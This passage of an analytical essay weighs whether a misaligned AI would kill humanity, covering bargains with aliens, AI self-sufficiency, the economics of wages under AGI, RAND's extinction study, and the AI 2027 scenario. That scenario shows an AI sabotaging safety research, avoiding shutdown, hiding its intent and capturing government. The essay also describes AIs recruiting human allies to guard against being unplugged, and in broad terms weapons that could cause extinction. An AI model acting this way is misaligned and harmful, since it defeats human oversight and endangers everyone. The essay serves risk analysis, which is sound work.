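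An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone offered it enough in return. Greenblatt puts more weight on such trades than on the AI's own kindness. In the simplest version, the AI would keep humans alive because it might later meet aliens who cared about species like ours and would trade for them. Soares thinks such a sale is plausible, but that the AI would more likely sell records of people's brains, which take few resources to store and, unlike living people, do not need food. The aliens might revive those people a billion years later, or alter them first, and Soares thinks most people would call this death.

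Acausal trade is a stranger possibility, because the two sides never make contact. Each works out what the other would do and acts as if they had made a deal. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, there may be other branches of reality in which humans built an AI that shares their values. Those humans could work out that an AI in our branch wants paperclips, and make some in their own branch if they predicted that it would spare the people here. The AI would spare people here if it expected those humans to make the paperclips and cared about paperclips in other branches.

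The compensation needed to spare humans could be small. Suppose humans keep control in one branch out of every thousand, and in the other 999 a month's delay loses the AI one part in 66 billion of its resources. To compensate all 999 AIs, the successful humans would have to give up about one part in 66 million of their resources. If humans succeeded in only one branch in a billion, they would have to give up about 1.5%. The reader with the lower estimate expected successful branches to be so rare that the humans in them would have very little to bargain with, which is partly why that reader gave deals with humans elsewhere only 1%.

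Humans who had kept control could also test AIs in simulations where the AIs wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward those that treated people well. An AI in the real world could not be sure it was not in such a test. If it thought there was a one in a million chance that it was, and that the reward would be worth a ten-thousandth of a universe, the expected gain from kindness would be one 10-billionth of a universe, which is more than it would lose from a month's delay.

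Soares objects that an AI would take part in any of these deals only if its choice changed how much it got. Understanding sophisticated theories of cooperation would not by itself make it generous to people. Anyone rich enough to pay the AI could also spend their resources on countless other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. Working out what each distant AI wanted would also take resources, since different AIs might want very different things. Even a tiny fraction of wealthy civilisations might be enough to pay for human survival, but these objections make it hard to justify a high probability for something that requires distant beings to exist, care about humans in particular and correctly predict an AI they will never meet.

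In later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough on its own at roughly 50%. If this is independent of outside payment, the chance of payment has to be about 70% for humans to have an 85% chance of surviving industrial expansion. Without any payment, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion rises from 15% to 50%. Adding his other two risks brings the total chance of extinction after a takeover to about 54%, more than twice his estimate.

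## When AI could do without people, and whether it could kill them all

An AI that cared nothing for people, and was offered nothing in return for sparing them, would still keep some of them alive for as long as it needed their work. Greenblatt's estimates start from a successful takeover, so they leave open how long that would be. The need ends once the AI can survive without people, which is the independence premise. Even then, it might not be able to find and kill every one of them, so the capability premise needs its own argument.

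### What AI still needs people for

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR describes a self-sufficient population of AIs as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need robots, power plants and chip factories as well as clever software. Cotra says today's systems clearly lack the abilities this requires.

Cotra later debated the idea with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* The table draws on that debate and an essay from the research group AI Impacts.

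| Need | What people do now | What would let AI do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run and adjust the machines in chip factories, often using know-how that nobody has written down | AI that has learned this know-how or can work it out by trial and error |
| Power | Operate and repair power plants and the grid | Robots that can maintain plants and build new ones |
| Repair | Replace cables, motors and worn-out parts | Reliable robots that can also repair each other |
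| Mining | Extract quartz, metals and fuel at sites around the world | Robots at every site |
| Other physical work | Unload trucks and carry parts between machines | General-purpose robots, or factories redesigned for simpler ones |
| Legal standing | Own property, sign contracts and hold permits | Human allies, or control of the government |

An AI needs legal standing only while courts and police can enforce the law, but it would need the other five for as long as it existed.

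AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. The grid would fail without its operators. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a supply chain in which only a few companies can do each step. The AI might try to learn this work afterwards, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals.

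One commenter objected that the essay overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems. For example, if idle chips barely age, an AI could make a six-year supply last sixty years by running only a tenth of its chips at a time. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, so sixty years could be enough. But a patient AI would have little reason to take the risk. It would lose only about one part in 550 million of its resources by waiting ten years, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly. It would gain far more if waiting made it even one percentage point more likely to survive. Its main reason to hurry would be that people might discover its plans or build a rival.

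This dependence protects only the people whose work the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Fifty million, for example, would be 0.6% of humanity. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and suppliers, so the AI would have to keep more people alive than that, but perhaps not most of the 8.3 billion. An AI that needs human labour therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason not to let billions die.

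The number of people an AI needed would fall as robots took over. If robots did 99% of the work of those 50 million people, the AI would still need half a million workers, but at 99.99% it would need only 5,000. Cotra thinks this difference matters a great deal, because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a few thousand people. Lee agrees that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them all. But he doubts that a few thousand would be enough, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world, and a mine in Chile that needs a person for even 1% of its work needs someone there to do it.

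### Robots and automated production in 2026

Software has advanced much faster than robots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). According to Cotra, robot makers were producing humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and those robots were not yet very useful.

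Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' minds, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to a fragile object, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee is also sceptical because of robots that seemed close to success years ago. He once wrote that Starship's delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels, seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of cases a decade ago, yet nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Factories already have specialised robots that do most of a task cheaply, while a person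 carries parts or fixes breakdowns. Lee expects this arrangement to last, because paying a person to do the final 1% is often cheaper than automating it.

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

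Some arithmetic helps explain the gap. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. If the robots last, there will be a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. If each robot wears out after a week, keeping 100 million at work will take 5.2 billion new or rebuilt robots a year, which production reaches in the twentieth year. Poor durability therefore delays a working stock of 100 million by only about six years, provided that production keeps doubling. Lee doubts that it would, because nobody would buy robots that kept breaking.

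Chipmakers are struggling to meet demand from AI companies, so Cotra expects them to automate as much as they can. Companies could therefore end AI's dependence on people for ordinary commercial reasons, without any AI planning it. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some alternative, but thinks it could take decades.

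People can at least monitor whether the independence premise is coming true. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes. She expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are still essential.

### Where human leverage ends in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine an AI that waits until it no longer needs people and then kills them. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind. They found this "race" ending the most plausible, then wrote a second in which development slows and humans stay in control.

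The story centres on Agent-4, an AI that a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses for research. Training has left it with drives to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most humans care about those of insects. The scenario therefore assumes the indifference premise, though it also describes how training might produce such an AI.

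In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

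Agent-4 still needs people for almost everything physical, and the committee could probably still shut it down, although it already handles the company's cybersecurity. It runs as 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, roughly equivalent to 18 million researchers. The copies design a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

The new AI then gains the government's trust. According to the scenario's summary, it uses its skills in planning and persuasion to smooth its spread through the economy, which is what people wanted anyway. Its remaining opponents lose credibility, and the government becomes very unlikely to shut it down. The United States then has it rapidly build up industry and manufacture robots.

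By 2029, according to a passage quoted in the newspaper Cityview (2025), everyone knows the AIs could overpower them. Many people live very comfortably on a basic income, while others go through the motions of their old jobs. Trust grows each week that nothing terrible happens. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon, and drones kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies, so even this AI has some use for a record of humanity.

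People lose their economic leverage when robots can keep the power plants and chip factories running by themselves. Until then, a general strike would seriously threaten the AI. But people become unable to use that leverage earlier, when the AI captures the government that could order a shutdown. The 6–4 vote is the last point in the story at which a small group could clearly have changed the outcome. The AI kills people last, when doing so no longer puts its own survival at risk.

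The robot build-up also looks like the fastest step by today's standards. If 10,000 robots were made in 2026 and production doubled every year, the total would reach about 310,000 by the end of 2030. The scenario needs superintelligence to speed up production far beyond that, perhaps by converting existing factories and directing human workers. This is possible, but Lee's examples are a reason to expect delays even with excellent planning.

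*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If everything from April 2025 onward happened at that pace, the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to early 2029, and an ending in mid-2030 would move to 2033. The group later moved its forecasts slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That update concerns milestones such as an AI so good at programming that a company would rather fire its human engineers than stop using it. It does not test whether robots will arrive on schedule. The 2025 grading doesn't either, because the scenario's robot build-up comes later.

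### Defeating humanity and killing everyone

An AI might not have to be much smarter than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the first AI that can do any intellectual job a person could do remotely. He estimates that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more computers, and could research ways to run themselves more cheaply.

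Karnofsky argues that AIs could guard against being unplugged by recruiting human allies to rent buildings and servers for them, so that their base would officially be human property. Even if different companies and governments each had their own AIs, this would not protect people if the AIs worked together against them. His argument is strong if AIs do coordinate on that scale. But he defines defeat as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so even if he is right, extinction is only one possible result.

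In a 2025 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to.

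RAND examined three threats. The first was nuclear war, which could cause extinction only by killing people everywhere or making farming impossible everywhere. There are just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland. Even if an AI chose targets to create the most smoke, the strikes would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did. RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with these weapons.

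To cause extinction, a disease would have to kill almost everyone it infected and reach people hiding from it. Vermeer points out that one with a death rate of 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors, it would have to kill all but one person in 2.8 million. RAND thought nearly complete lethality was probably achievable, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find other ways to kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither call this a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

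The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. RAND did not think that faster warming from carbon dioxide would be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and unlike disease, extreme heat would reach survivors without anyone having to look for them. An AI would have to organise enormous production of these gases and hide it from governments. RAND called this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

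RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The third of these is the independence premise, so RAND's study supports the view that an AI could not keep running if it killed everyone before it could do without them. The first is less clearly necessary, because an indifferent AI might kill people as a means to something else, such as preventing a rival. RAND ruled out accidental extinction only for the three threats it considered, which did not include waste heat from AI-run industry.

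### Survivors and unknown weapons

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, objected that RAND had studied the wrong sequence of events. Its 2025 reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that conquerors usually take control by showing that resistance is hopeless. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. Once an AI had control of the world, it could kill people by any method and over any length of time.

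The Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to survive, and the German army already had soldiers in the country. People who knew an AI would eventually kill them would have far less reason to surrender, but an AI could hide its intention, as one does in *AI 2027*. The reply is right that time matters greatly, because a disguised plan that had to work all at once would be much harder to carry out than a search that could go on for centuries.

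Suppose 800,000 people survived a catastrophe in scattered groups. If an AI found and killed 10% of them each year, while births otherwise raised their numbers by 2%, fewer than 1,000 would be left after about 80 years. At the same rate, the AI would reach the last person after about 160 years. Finding people would probably get harder as they became fewer, but an AI with enough drones and no opponents could keep looking.

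An indifferent AI might not bother to hunt down a few thousand foragers who could not build a rival. The capability premise could then be true but the conflict premise false for these last people, who could survive at least until the AI's industry spread to where they lived.

A later study also treats survival as a separate step in the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure might spread, escape human attempts to stop it, become a global catastrophe and finally leave no survivors. Each step needs its own evidence. They express part of this as a product, which for extinction through a catastrophe is

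chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − chance that some people survive it).

If an AI had a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and there was a 95% chance that someone would survive it, the chance of extinction by this route would be 1%. These numbers are only an example, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the real ones. They argue that evidence that a catastrophe is likely is not evidence about whether anyone would survive it. They add, correctly, that even a population too small to reproduce has not yet died out, but for most purposes such a population would only delay extinction by a lifetime.

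RAND's arithmetic about survivors treats the three threats separately, so it could be too reassuring if an AI used them together. RAND mentions that a disease would not need to be as lethal if other weapons then struck the remaining population centres. It also warns that a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. However, combining the threats would require an AI to control more systems and hide more preparations.

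The Existential Risk Observatory objects more broadly that a superintelligence might use methods that RAND's researchers could not think of. Military planners in 1900 would have left nuclear weapons out of any such study. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example of a strategy that would work. The group concedes in its essay that calculations can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios. No experiment could disprove the claim that an AI would find a method nobody has imagined.

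*AI 2027* compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy with predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. A beginner can't foresee how the chess program Stockfish will win, but can be confident that it will. But that confidence comes from Stockfish's long record of beating people, and no AI has a record of defeating humanity. Skill also can't win from every position, since Stockfish can't checkmate even a beginner if it has only a king left.

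RAND's study is therefore good evidence that it would be hard to reach everyone with known weapons, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could invent. The possibility of unknown weapons makes it unreasonable to give the capability premise a probability near zero. It doesn't justify near-certainty either, because people live on every continent and even a superintelligence would need some way to reach them all. An AI that already ran the world's industry and could keep searching for people for centuries would have the best chance.

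## What human work is worth once machines can do every task

People could lose their livelihoods without any AI attacking them. Most adults buy their food with wages or depend on someone who does. If machines made human work nearly worthless, people might be unable to afford food even if it was plentiful. Moravec similarly predicted that competing robot industries would push prices beyond what people could pay.

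His prediction assumes the independence premise and raises a question about the no-bargain premise, because a job is a bargain in which a worker trades time for the means to live. Economists usually approach the question by imagining artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task a human worker can, including physical work through robots. They also assume that whoever controls the machines pays for work and respects property instead of taking what they want.

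### Why trade might not pay for food

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose a person and a machine can each spend the day growing grain or sewing shirts.

| | Grain in a day | Shirts in a day | Grain given up for each shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 kg | 2 | 2 kg |
| Machine | 400 kg | 20 | 20 kg |

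The machine is a hundred times better than the person at growing grain but only ten times better at sewing. In the time the machine needs to make a shirt, it could grow 20 kg of grain, whereas the person could grow only 2 kg in the time they need to make one. If the person trades shirts to the machine's owner for 10 kg of grain each, they can earn 20 kg in a day, five times what they could grow, and the owner gives up half as much grain per shirt as they would by using the machine to sew it.

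Both sides gain from trade however good the machine is, but the person's gain may be very small. Suppose a new machine can sew 2,000 shirts in a day or, as before, grow 400 kg of grain. Its owner gives up 0.2 kg of grain for each shirt it sews, so the person, who sews two shirts a day, can earn at most 0.4 kg. Someone who needs 1 kg a day to live would do better growing grain again, but that requires a field. If machines can get far more grain from the same field, their owners can outbid the person for it. The person is still better off sewing for 0.4 kg than not trading at all, but will starve without some other income.

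### Labour that multiplies faster than land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about comparative advantage and explains why wages might fall that far. He wrote the essay for the research group Epoch AI, before he co-founded Mechanize. A subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

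Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is productivity. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker would add to output, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. An AGI that can do any job counts as extra labour. If a is 0.9 and the workforce grows a thousandfold while nothing else changes, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half. Productivity would have to double to keep the wage where it was. If a is 0.6, which is close to the share of income that workers receive today, the same growth cuts the wage by 94%, and productivity would have to rise about sixteenfold.

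Barnett thinks AGIs could multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take huge effort and slow permitting. But AGIs could also help build railways and invent better technology, so he adds a third input, land, whose supply is fixed. If labour and capital both grow n-fold and land has an exponent of c in the production function, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage.

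Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations on limited farmland kept most people close to subsistence. When wages fell below that level, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor, since machines could keep working for any wage that covered their energy and upkeep. Better technology might hold wages up for many years, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible.

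He guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within 100. The argument about the limits of technology does little to support the 20-year figure, because those limits may be thousands of years away. A shortage of land alone also seems unlikely to push wages that low so soon. A full-time American worker earns around $60,000 a year, and the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, so wages would have to fall by a factor of 55 to reach it. If land is the only fixed input, with an exponent of 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow more than 10^17-fold without any improvement in technology. If capital is fixed too and labour's exponent is 0.6, a 22,000-fold increase in labour would be enough. A crash within 20 years is therefore much more likely to come from a shortage of factories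 and power plants than from a shortage of land.

This calculation could be too reassuring because it holds the cost of living fixed. If computers and solar panels competed with farms for land, food could become unaffordable even if workers could still buy plenty of other things. The formula also assumes that producers can always find ways to use less land. If they can't, landowners will take a growing share of income, and wages will fall faster.

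Barnett expects people to have income besides wages, from investments, welfare or charity, so he does not predict that they will starve. He says they might, however, lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

### A race between automation and capital

Wages might collapse well before machines can do every job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The level rises as computers improve. As long as labour is scarce, output is

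Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, meaning not very easily, so the economy needs some of every task.

Automation then pulls wages in two directions. Machines produce more of what they can do, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but workers also crowd into fewer of those tasks. Wages rise at first and later fall. Labour stops being scarce when

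Φ = K / (K + L).

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work once 91% of all tasks, or ten elevenths, can be automated. At that point, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital. In an example with these amounts, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%.

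Building more capital postpones that point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some work always remains for people. With Korinek and Suh's main settings, wages can then keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by no more than 18% a year. But if the finite abilities of the human brain limit that complexity, machines eventually pass the limit and wages collapse, however much people invest. The table gives their simulation results.

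| What happens to human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share left to people shrinks by 1% a year for ever | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |
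| The share shrinks by 1% a year, but production also needs a fixed resource such as minerals | Peak after about ten years; labour is no longer scarce after 25 |

In the last row, wages fall even though people never run out of tasks, which supports Barnett's worry about fixed resources. Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society might reserve for humans, such as priest and judge. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce even when machines can do everything.

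Wages in this model can collapse without falling to subsistence. With the settings for the first four rows, the wage drops from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a cut of 64%. That would reduce a $60,000 salary to about $21,000, while the economy grew by 18% a year. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the philosopher and economist Philip Trammell doubts that a model like this can be used to predict where wages would settle. He argues that Korinek and Suh's estimate of a low final wage depends on an arbitrary choice about which part of the formula to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people. Another choice could give a very different wage, and Trammell says he confirmed this in discussion with Korinek.

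### How full automation could raise wages

Trammell thinks economic theory alone cannot settle whether full automation would raise or lower wages. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker and one kind of machine, the answer depends on whether people still add something that machines lack, even if machines could do the work without them, and on whether doubling all labour and capital would double output. The table shows what happens to wages as machines become very plentiful.

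| If labour and capital both double, output | People still add something | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Could go either way | Fall |
| Doubles | Rise | Could go either way |
| More than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Barnett's long-run argument belongs in the top right cell. Trammell considers the middle row a reasonable approximation for now, because only a small share of today's income goes to natural resources.

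Trammell argues that wages need not fall even if robots can do the same work as people. Many people find it obvious that they would, since nobody would pay a decent wage for work that a robot could do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that if a kilowatt-hour could produce so much, it would itself be worth a lot. Introducing robots would then be like adding people to the population, and if factories and tools multiplied along with the robots, each worker could earn as much as before.

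Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a full model on a similar idea. In it, computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Output eventually approaches

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do all the human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. (This is the simplest version, in which growth requires every kind of work.) A worker saves the computing power it would take to replace them, so

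wage = A × the computing power needed to do the same work.

Suppose it takes 100 chips to replace a nurse, and each chip could earn $1 an hour doing something else. The nurse's work is then worth $100 an hour. If better software lets one chip do the job, the nurse's work is worth $1 an hour, though by then a dollar might buy much more.

Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People might keep other jobs, in hospitality or the arts for example, but they could not earn more than it would cost to replace them, and their earnings would shrink towards zero as a share of total income. He estimates that a human brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers 10^21, so 8.3 billion brains still have at least 80,000 times as much capacity as the computers. He also cites an estimate that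 computers could eventually reach 10^54, when human brains would have less than one part in 10^26 of the total capacity.

Workers could still earn a good income from a tiny share of a vast economy. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise the economy's output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. Individual workers could still lose most of their income if a new program suddenly matched their skills.

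Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs anything scarce that machines also use. The workers would then be in the same position as the person who could not afford a field. Restrepo expects AGI to make more land and energy available, and he argues that the total of wages and rents would rise even if it did not. A family that owned a field could live well by renting it to a data centre, but the rise would be little help to people who owned no land, because they would have to outbid the data centre for a field.

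The zone would need tools as well as land. Trammell gives an example in which capital can either produce things on its own or help human workers:

Y = A × (1−z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1−α).

Here z is the share of capital that helps workers, A is the productivity of machines working alone, and B is the productivity of labour. As A rises, z falls, because investors move their money from tractors for farmers to factories without people. Workers have fewer tools, and their wages fall towards zero unless B also rises. If α is one third, a hundredfold rise in A cuts wages to a tenth, and B has to rise tenfold to restore them. Wages can fall this way even if land is unlimited, so this seems a more serious near-term danger than a shortage of land.

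### Whether people could go the way of horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people might lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900, even as railways spread. It peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which working horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

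People who think AGI will not make labour worthless often point to how well workers have done so far. By one common estimate, workers have received 50–60% of income for about 200 years, even though machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and new jobs appeared. Unskilled workers also joined a world market with hundreds of millions of more skilled people and grew richer by specialising.

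This is good evidence that partial automation need not harm workers, but weaker evidence about what happens when machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they collapse, so we would expect a long record of rising wages whether or not wages will eventually collapse. The number of American horses also grew for decades after the first railways before it fell.

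Unlike horses, people can learn to use new machines. This has made them more productive, though it helps less once the machines can run themselves. People can also own land and shares. Someone who owned even a small part of a rapidly growing economy could live without working, for as long as the law protected their property.

Companies could still have customers in an economy that left everyone destitute, because they can sell to one another. An automated mine, for example, could supply an automated factory that builds more mines. People without wages would be customers only if they had some other income to spend.

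Finally, customers might prefer human workers for some jobs. Chess programs have been far better than the best players for years, but professional players still earn a living. Restrepo doubts that this preference would extend to everything. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. But the preference would not have to be common to support workers' incomes. If the economy grew a hundredfold and its owners spent 1% of their income on human services, workers would earn as much in total as the whole economy produces today.

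That calculation assumes that the owners are people, or at least want something from people. An AI that was indifferent to humans and owned most of the wealth would have no reason to prefer a human musician or judge. The remaining horses in the United States also show how much such preferences matter. There are now more than 6 million, about twice as many as in 1960, although the two figures were counted in different ways. Most are kept because people enjoy riding, racing or owning them.

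### Jobs and wages in 2026

So far, the clearest changes in employment are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

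Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest, so it fell 19% in the exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. The gap had been 13% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed.

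Critics think remote work may explain much of the pattern, because new employees are harder to train from a distance. WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that attributed nearly two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. The study compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2024, so it does not cover the more capable AI systems of the past two years.

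Schrager's *Can't Find a Job After Graduation?* reports that the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, using data up to 2025. The link between AI and weak hiring of junior staff disappeared once they accounted for remote work, according to CNA's *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame*. Junior hiring was weak in law, for example, which CNA counts as less exposed to AI but which can often be done remotely. Hiring of receptionists, who are highly exposed to AI but usually work in person, held up better.

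In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists after they control for remote work and exclude technology companies. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. This caution seems right, since two careful studies reach different conclusions about whether remote work explains the pattern.

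Other evidence also suggests that any effect is still small. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, which implied a slight effect on overall unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. That could fit with the 19% gap if young people who would once have become programmers are finding other work.

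*AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that 88% of graduates aged 22 to 26 had jobs in September 2026, down one percentage point from three years earlier. Employment among young people without degrees has fallen slightly more since 2019, although their jobs are generally less exposed to AI. This makes it harder to blame AI for the whole decline.

These studies all look at an economy where AI does some tasks in some jobs. Barnett and Restrepo, by contrast, assume that machines can do every task, and today's robots are far from that. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse earlier, when machines can do most tasks but people are still needed for the rest. If AI were already making human labour plentiful, we would also expect pay to fall across many occupations, but these studies report no such fall.

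It is harder to say how close the economy is to the point where wages would start to fall. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines doing 61% of tasks. With the capital available at that point, labour would stop being scarce once machines did 82%. But they chose 61% to make their model match workers' share of income, and nobody has measured the real figure. Because wages in the model can rise until shortly before they collapse, good pay today is weak evidence that a collapse is far off. Tracking which tasks employers still cannot automate at any price would be more informative, but payroll records do not include that.

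## Whether a far stronger AI would trade with humans or take from them

Models of wages assume that employers pay for work and respect property. An AI that no court or army could restrain might take what it wanted instead. According to the no-bargain premise, nothing people could offer or threaten would make such an AI spare them. Comparative advantage doesn't refute this premise, because it shows only that both sides can gain more by trading than by not trading, and the stronger side might gain even more by robbing the weaker one.

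### Why people do not trade with ants

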